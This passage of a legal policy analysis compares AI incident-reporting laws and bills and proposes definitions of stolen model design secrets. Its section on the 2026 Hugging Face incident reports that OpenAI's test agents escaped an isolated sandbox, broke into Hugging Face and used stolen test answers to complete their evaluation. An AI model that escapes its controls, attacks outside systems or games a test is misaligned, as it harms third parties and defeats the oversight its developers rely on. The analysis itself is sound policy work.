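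New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it (text on Counsel Stack), covered theft of weights that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm." The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Like SB 1047, it had a separate category for the critical failure of controls. An earlier State Senate draft had the same test for theft and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the maximums in the law as legislators later rewrote it.

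Governor Kathy Hochul then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised on a version that used much of California's language. Hochul had proposed giving developers 15 days to report an incident, and only once it had definitely happened, but the final deal kept the legislature's 72-hour deadline and reasonable-belief standard, as Route Fifty reported in *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

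New York thus adopted the harm condition as part of a package meant to match California. Illinois later used the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The agreement among the three states is weak evidence that the condition is a good idea, because California chose it in a late round of concessions and the other two largely copied the result. New York's faster deadline also does little to get stolen weights disclosed, because the 72 hours start only when a developer reasonably believes that a critical safety incident has occurred, which still means believing that someone has been hurt.

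### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16 and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack. On July 21 OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI had built the agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model and was testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. For the test, the researchers had switched off some of the usual safeguards and put the agents in an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. No human appears to have told them to do so.

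Arnold and Llerena say state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. They discuss all three laws, but only California's was in force in July 2026. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident are easy to rule out, because there was no physical injury and the financial damage was limited. The harm was too small to meet the definition of catastrophic risk, but the incident otherwise fits it well. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are on the list of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic.

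That leaves the category for deceptive models, which has several elements that must all be present.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, which resembles cheating. But Arnold and Llerena note that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide their actions. This is a serious obstacle to classifying the incident as deceptive, because bypassing restrictions is not deceptive in itself and the statute does not define deception. Submitting stolen answers as the agents' own work would be better evidence, if that is what happened.

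**Subverting controls or monitoring.** The isolated environment was a control, and the agents defeated it. There is little room for doubt here.

**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** Arnold and Llerena think this element is arguably met because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill on set tasks, not provoke an attack on a real company. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test invites a model to get around restrictions, but that reply is weak because the behavior in question is deceiving OpenAI to escape its controls, and the researchers had designed the environment to prevent escape.

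Arnold and Llerena consider **materially increased catastrophic risk** the hardest element to satisfy. Most improvements in AI increase the possible consequences of what agents do, and this incident fell far short of mass injury or $1 billion in damage. They are probably too pessimistic, because the incident only has to demonstrate increased *risk*, which does not require the harm to be close. An agent that escapes its developer's controls and attacks an outside company shows that a larger attack of the same kind is more plausible than it seemed. Still, the law does not specify the baseline for measuring the increase, or how large an increase is material.

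The larger problem is that an incident must meet every condition to be reportable. A lawyer might think there is a 60% chance that a court would find deception, an 85% chance that it would find the evaluation was not designed to elicit the deception, and a 50% chance that it would find materially increased risk. If those judgments are independent, the chance that the incident was reportable is only about 26%. The percentages are illustrative, and the judgments may well be correlated, but a company can have a respectable argument for not reporting even when it would probably lose on most of the individual conditions.

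Arnold and Llerena are therefore right that the law did not clearly require a report, although the case that it did is stronger than they suggest. That case depends mainly on whether the agents concealed their actions, and OpenAI has the best evidence about that. SB 53's reporting section does not require a developer to record why it decided an incident was not reportable, so the state may have nothing to review. Because reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

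California might still have learned something later, because large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. If OpenAI assessed what the escape implied for that risk, the summary should reflect that assessment, but the law does not require the summary to describe individual incidents.

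### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act applies to more models than the state laws do. Its safety duties cover general-purpose models trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the state threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. Article 55 requires the companies that provide these models to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

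Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This list also requires harm, but its condition is wider than the one in the American laws because serious harm to property is enough, with no $1 billion minimum. The list does not mention theft, so on the Act's wording alone, a developer whose weights were stolen could argue that it had nothing to report until someone used them to cause one of the listed harms.

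The voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI goes further. It sets out steps developers can take to comply with the Act. In Commitment 9, signatories agree to report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the type of incident. Kodama and Chen summarize these deadlines as follows.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption to critical infrastructure | 2 days |
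| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to property, the environment, or people's health or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The Code lists a serious breach separately from death and injury, so a signatory should report stolen weights within five days even if nobody has been hurt. Each of the Act's harms already has its own deadline, so the entry for breaches would be almost redundant if, as a developer could argue, the Code only set deadlines for incidents that already meet the Act's definition. In the example of the hospital attack, a signatory that discovered the theft on March 1 would have to report it by about March 6, seven months before any of the three states required a report.

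The list does not mention design secrets, but the word "including" makes exfiltration of weights only one example of a serious breach. The theft of a developer's complete training code could well be another. The theft of a few discussions from a staff forum is much more doubtful, because the Code is about risks from models, and a developer could say that the forum had no direct connection to any model's safety. A regulator could therefore argue that the Code covers design secrets, but would have almost no basis for arguing that the American definition does.

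The Hugging Face incident also fits the Code more easily than SB 53. OpenAI has signed the Code, and its entry for a serious cybersecurity breach does not require deception or an injury. The main uncertainty is whether the Act covered both models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, and at least one of the two was unreleased. The same exclusion could matter if someone stole the weights of a developer's newest model before its release.

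The EU also expects much more detail than the states. Signatories must send further reports at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Their reports must explain the root cause, the chain of events, and the corrective measures they have taken or recommend. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years.

Signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, but Meta declined to sign. Companies that have not signed must still comply with the Act, and the European Commission expects them to explain how their own measures do so. They can do this by comparing those measures with the Code, so Meta might find it hard to defend a policy of not reporting stolen weights. But Meta has not made the Code's five-day commitment, and the Act's own definition does not clearly require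 it to report such a theft.

According to Kodama and Chen's January 2026 guide, the Commission was to begin enforcing the Act in August 2026. The Act's duties, including the duty to report serious incidents, had applied since August 2025, and signatories were already expected to follow the Code. Once enforcement begins, the Commission can demand information and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33.3 billion, so a fine based on that year could exceed $1 billion. The largest fine for a first violation in any of the three states is $1 million.

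### Trade secrets under NIS2

The EU also has a general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, which covers companies in important sectors, much as CIRCIA will in the United States. A covered company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The reports go to a national cybersecurity authority or response team.

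Under European Commission Regulation 2024/2690, an incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of a company's trade secrets. The regulation applies to cloud providers, data centers, online search engines, social networks and several other services. An incident can qualify even if nobody is hurt, and the company does not have to estimate what the loss would mean to investors. A secret training method would normally be a trade secret if the developer had taken reasonable steps to protect it.

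It is not always clear whether a developer belongs to one of the listed categories. Google and Microsoft are the clearest candidates because they run large cloud businesses. A company that only sells access to its own models could argue that it provides answers, not the shared computing resources that define a cloud service. The regulation also protects only the covered company's own trade secrets, so a developer that provides the service through a European subsidiary might claim that the stolen secrets belonged to its American parent.

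## Definitions proposed in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several bills in 2026 that would make frontier developers report incidents to the federal government, but none had become law by early December. Two bills, the FRONTIER Act introduced in July and the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a developer to report a theft of model weights even if it injured nobody, which the three state laws do not require. Neither bill would require a report when someone steals only a written training method, although the AI Incident Reporting Act would let the Secretary of Commerce add such thefts by regulation.

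### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident has the same four categories as the state laws but drops the injury requirement from two of them. Those two categories cover any unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control of the model.

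In the earlier example, a developer discovers on March 1, 2027 that an intruder has copied its best model's weights, seven months before investigators trace a patient's death to the stolen copy. If the bill were in force, the developer would have to report the theft by March 4, because the 72 hours run from when it has enough facts to reasonably believe the theft occurred. The state laws would not require a report until October.

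The bill also requires a developer to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Unlike the states' 24-hour rule, this one could apply to stolen weights before anyone is hurt, for example if someone credibly threatened to use the stolen model in an attack.

Each day of delay is a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1 million. A developer that hid the March theft until October 1 could owe about $210 million, far more than any of the three states could impose for a first violation. The fines also apply to smaller frontier developers.

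Reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The under secretary would also write the Act's regulations and license outside auditors. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports. The public would see only anonymized totals in an annual report to Congress, starting in 2028.

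The theft category covers a wide range of events, but only when they involve model weights. An employee who opened a weights file without permission would trigger a report even if the file never left the company, which developers may reasonably think excessive. The bill defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. This definition excludes descriptions of training methods and even complete copies of the training code.

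The definition may also exclude weights stolen during training, because a frontier model is one that a developer *has trained* with more than 10^26 operations. If a thief copied a model halfway through a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the developer could argue that the stolen file was not yet a frontier model, although the thief might be able to finish the training.

The Under Secretary could require additional information in reports, and might use that power to ask whether an intruder who took weights also took design secrets. The answer would be useful, but the question would apply only to incidents already reportable for another reason.

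### From the first draft to the November revision

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan circulated about seven weeks earlier. That draft had already dropped the states' requirement of actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft did not cover incidents in which a model deceives its developer, and it applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue. The July bill added the deception category and removed the revenue minimum from the basic reporting duty. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill also cut the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

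Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. The main known change concerns state law. The July bill would have overridden new state laws on incident reporting, outside audits and risk disclosures (Foundation for American Innovation, *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*). The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

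Even if the federal definition still covers only weights, the revised bill would let a state make the theft of design secrets such as training methods reportable, provided the state's law counted as stronger. The July bill would probably have overridden such a law.

The bill also lost its Republican lead with the revision. Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan is still talking to Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new version. Their comparison does not cover the definition of an incident, so the July wording may have changed.

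### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsors a narrower bill that deals only with reporting, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The bill has no fixed computing threshold. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and would cover those developers. It could also cover a company that substantially modified someone else's model, which matters because a thief might get the weights from that company instead of the original developer.

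A covered developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. In the March 2027 example, the report would be due by March 8, four days later than under the FRONTIER Act. The Secretary could set a shorter deadline and would have to require faster reports where serious harm was imminent or under way. The maximum fine would be $2 million, and again each day would count separately.

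Theft of weights is reportable even if it causes no injury, and so is attempted theft if the developer reasonably thinks it had a credible prospect of success. The drafting is clumsy because the bill refers to access to, theft of, or attempted theft of weights "that the developer reasonably assesses had a credible prospect of obtaining", without identifying who might have obtained what. The condition most naturally applies to attempts, but a developer might argue that it also applies to unauthorized access. Under that reading, the developer would not have to report an intruder who reached the storage system but had no way to copy the file.

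A separate clause covers near misses, which are listed incidents that were reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and failed to happen only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. For example, a developer would have to report an intruder who gained full control of the server that holds the weights but didn't realize what the files were. If the intruder had started copying the weights and the developer's own monitoring had cut the connection halfway through, the near-miss clause would not apply, but the event could still be reportable as a credible attempt.

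The bill also requires developers to report capabilities even when nothing has gone wrong, including the ability to speed up serious cyberattacks, help people make weapons of mass destruction, or automate AI research without prompting in ways that could threaten national security or public safety. Since leading developers already warn about biological attacks, almost every new top model might require a report. The department would then receive reports of theft alongside routine notices about model releases, and would need enough staff to tell them apart.

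### Whether a training method can be a "model weight"

Moran's definition of weights is wider than the FRONTIER Act's. It covers parameters, numerical values "or other internal artifacts" of a model that are "sufficient to reproduce, substantially reproduce, or enable the operational use of the model". It might therefore cover a ten-page description of the method that produced a developer's best model, if an intruder who copied the description could use it to reproduce the model.

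The developer has a strong argument that those pages are not weights, because the artifacts must be internal to a model. A document about training describes how the company made the model and is not part of it. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things similar to the items before it, which here are parameters and numerical values. They may also consider the ordinary meaning of the defined term, and engineers would not call a document a model weight.

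The pages are probably not enough to reproduce the model either. The thief would still have to assemble the data, write the code, pay for the computing power and fill in whatever the description left out.

The government could reply that "sufficient" cannot mean sufficient on its own, because even a thief with the weights needs computing power and the model's architecture to run them. If the definition allows for that, it might also allow for the cost of retraining. This argument is strongest when the thief takes a complete package of training code, data and settings. Retraining from the package would not produce identical weights, but the definition covers substantial reproduction. The government would still have to show that the package was an internal artifact *of the model*, and it would more likely lose than win on that point.

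The theft of a complete training package is arguably reportable, but the theft of the ten pages almost certainly isn't. The theft of a single improvement, such as a better way of cleaning data, is even less likely to qualify, because nobody could reproduce a model from it alone. The discussions copied from OpenAI's staff forum in 2023 wouldn't qualify for the same reason, unless they were far more complete than anyone has reported. Distillation falls outside the definition because a distiller collects a model's answers, which are not internal to it.

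The bill covers more material when a model, rather than a person, tries to take it. A developer must report behavior suggesting that a model is trying, on its own initiative, to transfer weights "or related model artifacts" out of a testing environment without authorization. The bill does not define "related model artifacts", but the phrase could plausibly include training code. A developer might therefore have to report an AI agent's attempt to send training code to an outside server, but would have no clear duty to report a person's successful theft of the same code.

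The Secretary could remove this inconsistency. The bill allows the department to add, through rulemaking, any other incident relating to serious harm to national security or public safety. A regulation covering the theft of training methods by foreign governments would fit well within that power. One covering every theft of training methods would be more open to challenge, because many such thefts hurt only the developer's business.

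The phrase "other nonpublic model information", from Representative Bob Latta's June 2026 amendment, fits design secrets better. If Congress added those words after "model weights" in the FRONTIER Act's theft category, the category would probably cover an unpublished account of how a developer trained an existing frontier model. It might not cover a method for a future model, because that model would not exist yet. The phrase also sets no minimum importance, so read literally it could cover a model's planned release date.

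### Licensing, government evaluators and a shutdown power

Other proposals deal mainly with what the government may do about dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block unacceptably dangerous models, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

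Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current bills, but they compare the bills' powers over models, not their incident-reporting terms. Those powers alone would do little to alert the government to a theft. An evaluator who tests models inside a company might hear about a break-in, but testing a model does not reveal that someone has copied it. The liability provision, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, concerns what a model does, so it would not obviously cover a rival's use of a stolen training method.

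Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The companies would have to report incidents and build the technical means to carry out such orders. A shutdown order is useful against a model that its developer still runs, but it would not stop a thief from running a stolen copy elsewhere, and it would not apply to a stolen training method.

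Whether a proposal covers design secrets can depend on how it defines model weights and whether it lets a regulator add new kinds of incident. Moran's reporting bill gets most of its flexibility from letting a regulator add them.

### Support and objections

Moran has described his reporting bill as an early-warning mechanism for policymakers, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters. The bill fits that purpose because it would require the Commerce Secretary to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about the most urgent reports within 48 hours and the rest within 30 days.

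The FRONTIER Act's sponsors drew on the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had attributed to its own agents two days before they introduced the bill. The release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office announcing the bill included a statement that called the agents' escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would probably have required OpenAI to report the escape as a loss of control, a term it does not define. But the report would have been confidential, so only officials would have seen it.

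Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the July bill would override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations (ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*). The second objection is slightly overstated, because the bill lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident confidentially, including an employee who knew about a concealed theft of weights. However, the Under Secretary must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. An employee would also need protection from dismissal, which critics found missing from the bill.

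A broader complaint is that reporting does not improve security. In September, ARI (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They also accused AI companies of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models. Their argument supports adding security requirements to a reporting rule, but it does not justify having no reporting rule, because a regulator that never hears about thefts cannot easily tell whether its standards work.

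The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the term "critical safety incident" in a separate policy framework could run into the same unsettled definitions as CIRCIA. The FRONTIER Act is fairly clear about stolen weights, but the warning applies better to "loss of control", since companies could disagree about whether an agent that briefly ignores an instruction qualifies.

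### Prospects and comparison

House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On September 1, Trahan urged the Energy and Commerce Committee to take up the FRONTIER Act, calling existing federal governance "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). The bill, which dates from July, was still before the committee later in September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*).

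Bills that do not pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and could change the definitions when they do. Democrats retake Congress in January, which should help Trahan and Schiff, although only the SAFE AI Act among the three newest proposals has a Republican sponsor.

The table compares the reporting terms of the July FRONTIER Act and Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act.

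| | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covered company | Any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Developers that the Commerce Secretary designates, including some that modify others' models |
| Asset | Weights, meaning numerical parameters | Weights, including other internal artifacts sufficient to reproduce or run a model |
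| Security event | Unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration | Unauthorized access, theft, credible attempted theft, and near misses that luck averted |
| Harm condition for theft | None | None |
| Reporting clock | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and state attorneys general who opt in | Secretary of Commerce, who informs congressional leaders |
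| Theft of design secrets alone | Not covered | Not covered, except arguably a complete training package; the Secretary could add more by regulation |

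## Drafting a rule: which stolen information should count

A rule that covers design secrets has to define them, which the bills in Congress mostly avoid by defining only model weights. Drafters could use a list of technical categories, the trade-secret definition in federal law, a test of how much computing power or time the information would save a rival, or a confidential register that each developer files in advance. Each works badly alone, so the most practical rule would probably combine the list with a register and use the test to cover important secrets that a developer left off its register.

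### Why weights are easier to define

Weights are a file, so a statute can define them in a sentence, as the FRONTIER Act does, and investigators can often tell from server logs whether someone copied them. One of RAND's security benchmarks requires companies to keep weights only on servers, not laptops. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think isolating design secrets completely would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, because researchers have to use and discuss them every day.

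The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal something in casual conversation. Some thought the attention mechanism, the central idea of the transformer design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

Companies' own commitments focus on protecting weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), by the evaluation organization METR, compared 12 developers' published safety policies and found security measures for weights in 11. Its list of nine common elements includes nothing comparable for design secrets.

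### A list of technical categories

A statute could list the kinds of knowledge it protects:

> "Covered design information" means non-public information about (1) a model's architecture or training algorithm; (2) methods of selecting, cleaning, generating or mixing training data, and the resulting datasets; (3) methods of improving a model after its initial training; (4) methods of making a trained model cheaper, faster or more capable in use; or (5) experimental results that show how performance changes with model size, data or computing power.

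Most of this wording adapts the three categories of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who wrote them to guide companies' security and not as a legal definition. An engineer could apply the list within minutes of learning what an intruder took, without having to estimate the secret's value or identify the thief.

Data methods need their own item because they may account for most of the recent progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public model designs and datasets from each year from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, far fewer than a frontier run, so the ratio may differ at that scale. The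 item should also cover finished datasets, because a thief who has the cleaned data doesn't need to know how the developer cleaned it.

The list's main weakness is that it sets no minimum for how important the information must be. Emailing a minor tuning trick to the wrong address would trigger a report, just as stealing a new architecture would. Narrower items would reduce the number of trivial reports, but they would also become outdated quickly. A detailed list from early 2024 might have missed the methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI introduced these models later that year.

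### The trade-secret definition

A shorter statute could borrow a definition that courts already know:

> "Covered design information" means a trade secret, as defined in 18 U.S.C. 1839(3), that concerns how a developer designs, trains or runs a general-purpose AI model.

Under U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any scientific, technical or business information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. It does not matter how the information is stored. Even facts an employee has memorized can qualify under *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

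This definition would never need a technical update, and it covers promising methods that nobody has yet tried at full scale. But the Justice Department's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, an archived guide for prosecutors, calls the definition "very broad". Without the sample's limit to AI design, it would cover customer lists and pricing plans.

Even with that limit, the rule would cover sensitive information that is of little use to a thief. OpenAI's record of its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well they predict unseen text, was probably a trade secret until the company's chief scientist published it in November 2026. The figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, as Pachocki acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), but they would not show competitors how to train a better model.

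The requirement of reasonable measures could create a loophole in a disclosure rule. A company that had protected its research forum badly could argue that the contents were not trade secrets and that it therefore had nothing to report. This argument would undermine any lawsuit against the thief, but a company that preferred silence to a lawsuit might still make it. A drafter could close the loophole by dropping the requirement and keeping the rest of the definition.

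A drafter can use the statute's test for how someone got the information with any of these definitions. The statute defines "improper means" to include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and espionage, and to exclude reverse engineering and independent discovery. A rival that worked out a method from a published model would therefore not trigger a report. Distillation through accounts opened under false names is harder to classify, because the false name may be misrepresentation but the developer sells the model's answers to any customer.

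### A test of compute or time saved

A functional test asks what the stolen information would do for someone else:

> "Covered design information" means non-public information that would let a competent developer reach a given level of model performance with at least 50 percent less computing power, or at least three months sooner, than publicly known methods would allow. These thresholds apply to the combined information taken in related incidents.

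The 50% and three months are illustrative. The calculation uses what *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calls a compute-equivalent gain. If a method has a gain of *f*, a developer that uses it needs only *C/f* operations to match a model that would otherwise take *C*, a saving of *C* × (1 − 1/*f*).

Suppose a rival is about to start a training run of 10^27 operations when it obtains a stolen method with a gain of 3. It can reach the same performance with about 3.3 × 10^26 operations, which saves 6.7 × 10^26, or two-thirds of the run. If the run would have cost $1 billion, the saving is about $670 million. The rival could also use the full 10^27 operations and get a model that would otherwise have taken 3 × 10^27.

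The result depends on how well the developer knows the gain.

| True gain | Operations needed | Saving | Meets the 50% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 9% | No |
| 1.5 | 6.7 × 10^26 | 33% | No |
| 2 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 50% | Yes, just |
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 67% | Yes |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 75% | Yes |
| 6 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 83% | Yes |

A developer whose best estimate of the gain is 3 might reasonably think the true figure lies anywhere between 1.5 and 6. Overestimating the gain is the bigger problem for the test, because a true gain of 1.5 would halve the saving and the theft would no longer be reportable, while a true gain of 6 would raise the saving by only 17 percentage points.

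Uncertainty this wide is realistic because some methods help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers in which a design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations might cut it by a factor of 4 at 10^25. A developer that had tested the design only at the smaller scale would calculate a saving of 9%, while a thief with a large cluster would save 75%.

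Gundlach and colleagues found an effect of this kind when they compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times to 29 times as they required better performance. Most of the other changes they tested helped about equally at every size, so small tests are still informative. But all their models were tiny by current standards, and nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the pattern holds at 10^27 operations.

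The test works well even for secrets that fit in one sentence. Researchers reported in 2022 that developers should increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion as computing power grows. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 levels of computing power, this advice reduced the amount needed for training by a factor of about 3.7, a saving of 73%. If someone had stolen the advice before publication, that saving would have made the theft reportable.

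However, the 50% threshold would miss most single improvements, since most of the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than a factor of 2. The sample wording therefore counts related thefts together. Five improvements of a factor of 1.3 each would multiply to 3.7, though combined improvements usually fall short of the product. In the same experiments, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. With a similar discount on a logarithmic scale, the five improvements would be worth about 2.4, which is still over the threshold.

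A drafter also has to choose carefully how to measure performance. Developers track pretraining loss and can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. If the statute measured performance by loss alone, a stolen method for teaching a model to reason would appear to save nothing.

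The alternative threshold of three months depends on how quickly the field improves. A threefold gain is a year's lead if methods improve threefold each year, and a shorter one if they improve faster.

| Yearly improvement across the field | Time the field takes to gain a factor of 3 |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 19 months |
| 3 times | 12 months |
| 10 times | 5.7 months |
| 50 times | 3.4 months |

Researchers disagree on which row is right. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the rate at about 3 times a year, based on the falling cost of running open models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times for training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and lists published estimates from 1.1 to 300. The high estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is 16 to 60 times for matching a level that some model has already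 reached, arguably the most relevant measure for a rival trying to catch up. The stolen method in the example would pass a three-month threshold even at 60 times a year. With a six-month threshold, it would pass at 3 times a year and narrowly fail at 10.

The company would supply the numbers, as it does when judging materiality under the SEC's rule. But an internal experiment that recorded a threefold gain is harder to explain away than a forecast of lost revenue, and the gain is the same whether the developer is Anthropic or a small part of Alphabet. The new rule should require companies to keep those test results after a theft.

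### A confidential register

A register would settle most of these arguments before anything is stolen:

> A covered developer must file a confidential register that lists, by code name, each body of technical knowledge in its highest sensitivity category, and must update the register every 90 days. "Covered design information" means information that belongs to a registered entry, or that the developer would have had to register at its next update.

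After a theft, the security team would only have to check whether the stolen files belonged to an entry. The filing would contain no technical content, because a central description of every developer's best methods would be a very attractive target for spies. The developer would keep the index linking code names to documents.

Some developers may already have most of what they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security for design secrets. The third, meant to stop organized criminals and disloyal employees, includes formal sensitivity labels, code names and lists of who may see what. At the second level, companies just limit sensitive research to the teams that need it. They note that a company might reasonably choose the fourth level for its weights and only the second for its design secrets. Such a company would have to build a classification system before it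 could file anything.

The obvious weakness is that the developer decides what to register, so a company that wanted few reports could put very little in its highest category. Companies would have some reason to register more, since registering a secret would help prove in a later lawsuit that they had taken reasonable measures to protect it. An agency could also compare registers and question a large developer that listed three entries when its competitors each listed fifty. Neither check would reliably catch a company that left out its most embarrassing losses.

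### Combining the definitions

The table applies the four sample definitions to thefts from a developer that keeps an honest register.

| Stolen item | Category list | Trade secret | Compute or time test | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-page description of a method with a gain of 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tuning trick that saves 2% | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Record of past models' pretraining loss | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
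| Valuable method from a badly protected forum | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes, if registered |
| Promising idea that nobody has tested | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Perhaps |

A combined rule would use the category list to limit reporting to information about AI design. A developer would have to report a theft of such information if it was on the register or if the developer had reasonable grounds to believe it met the compute or time test. The register would make most decisions quick, and the test would stop a company from avoiding the duty by registering nothing.

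This largely answers the complaint that such a rule would flood an agency with trivial reports. A stolen tuning trick would not count, and a company would rarely need the compute test. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because "reasonable grounds" leaves room for dispute and the untested idea in the last row would remain a hard case. But companies already apply vaguer standards, such as materiality, and there would be much less to dispute about registered secrets.

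### How quickly methods spread anyway

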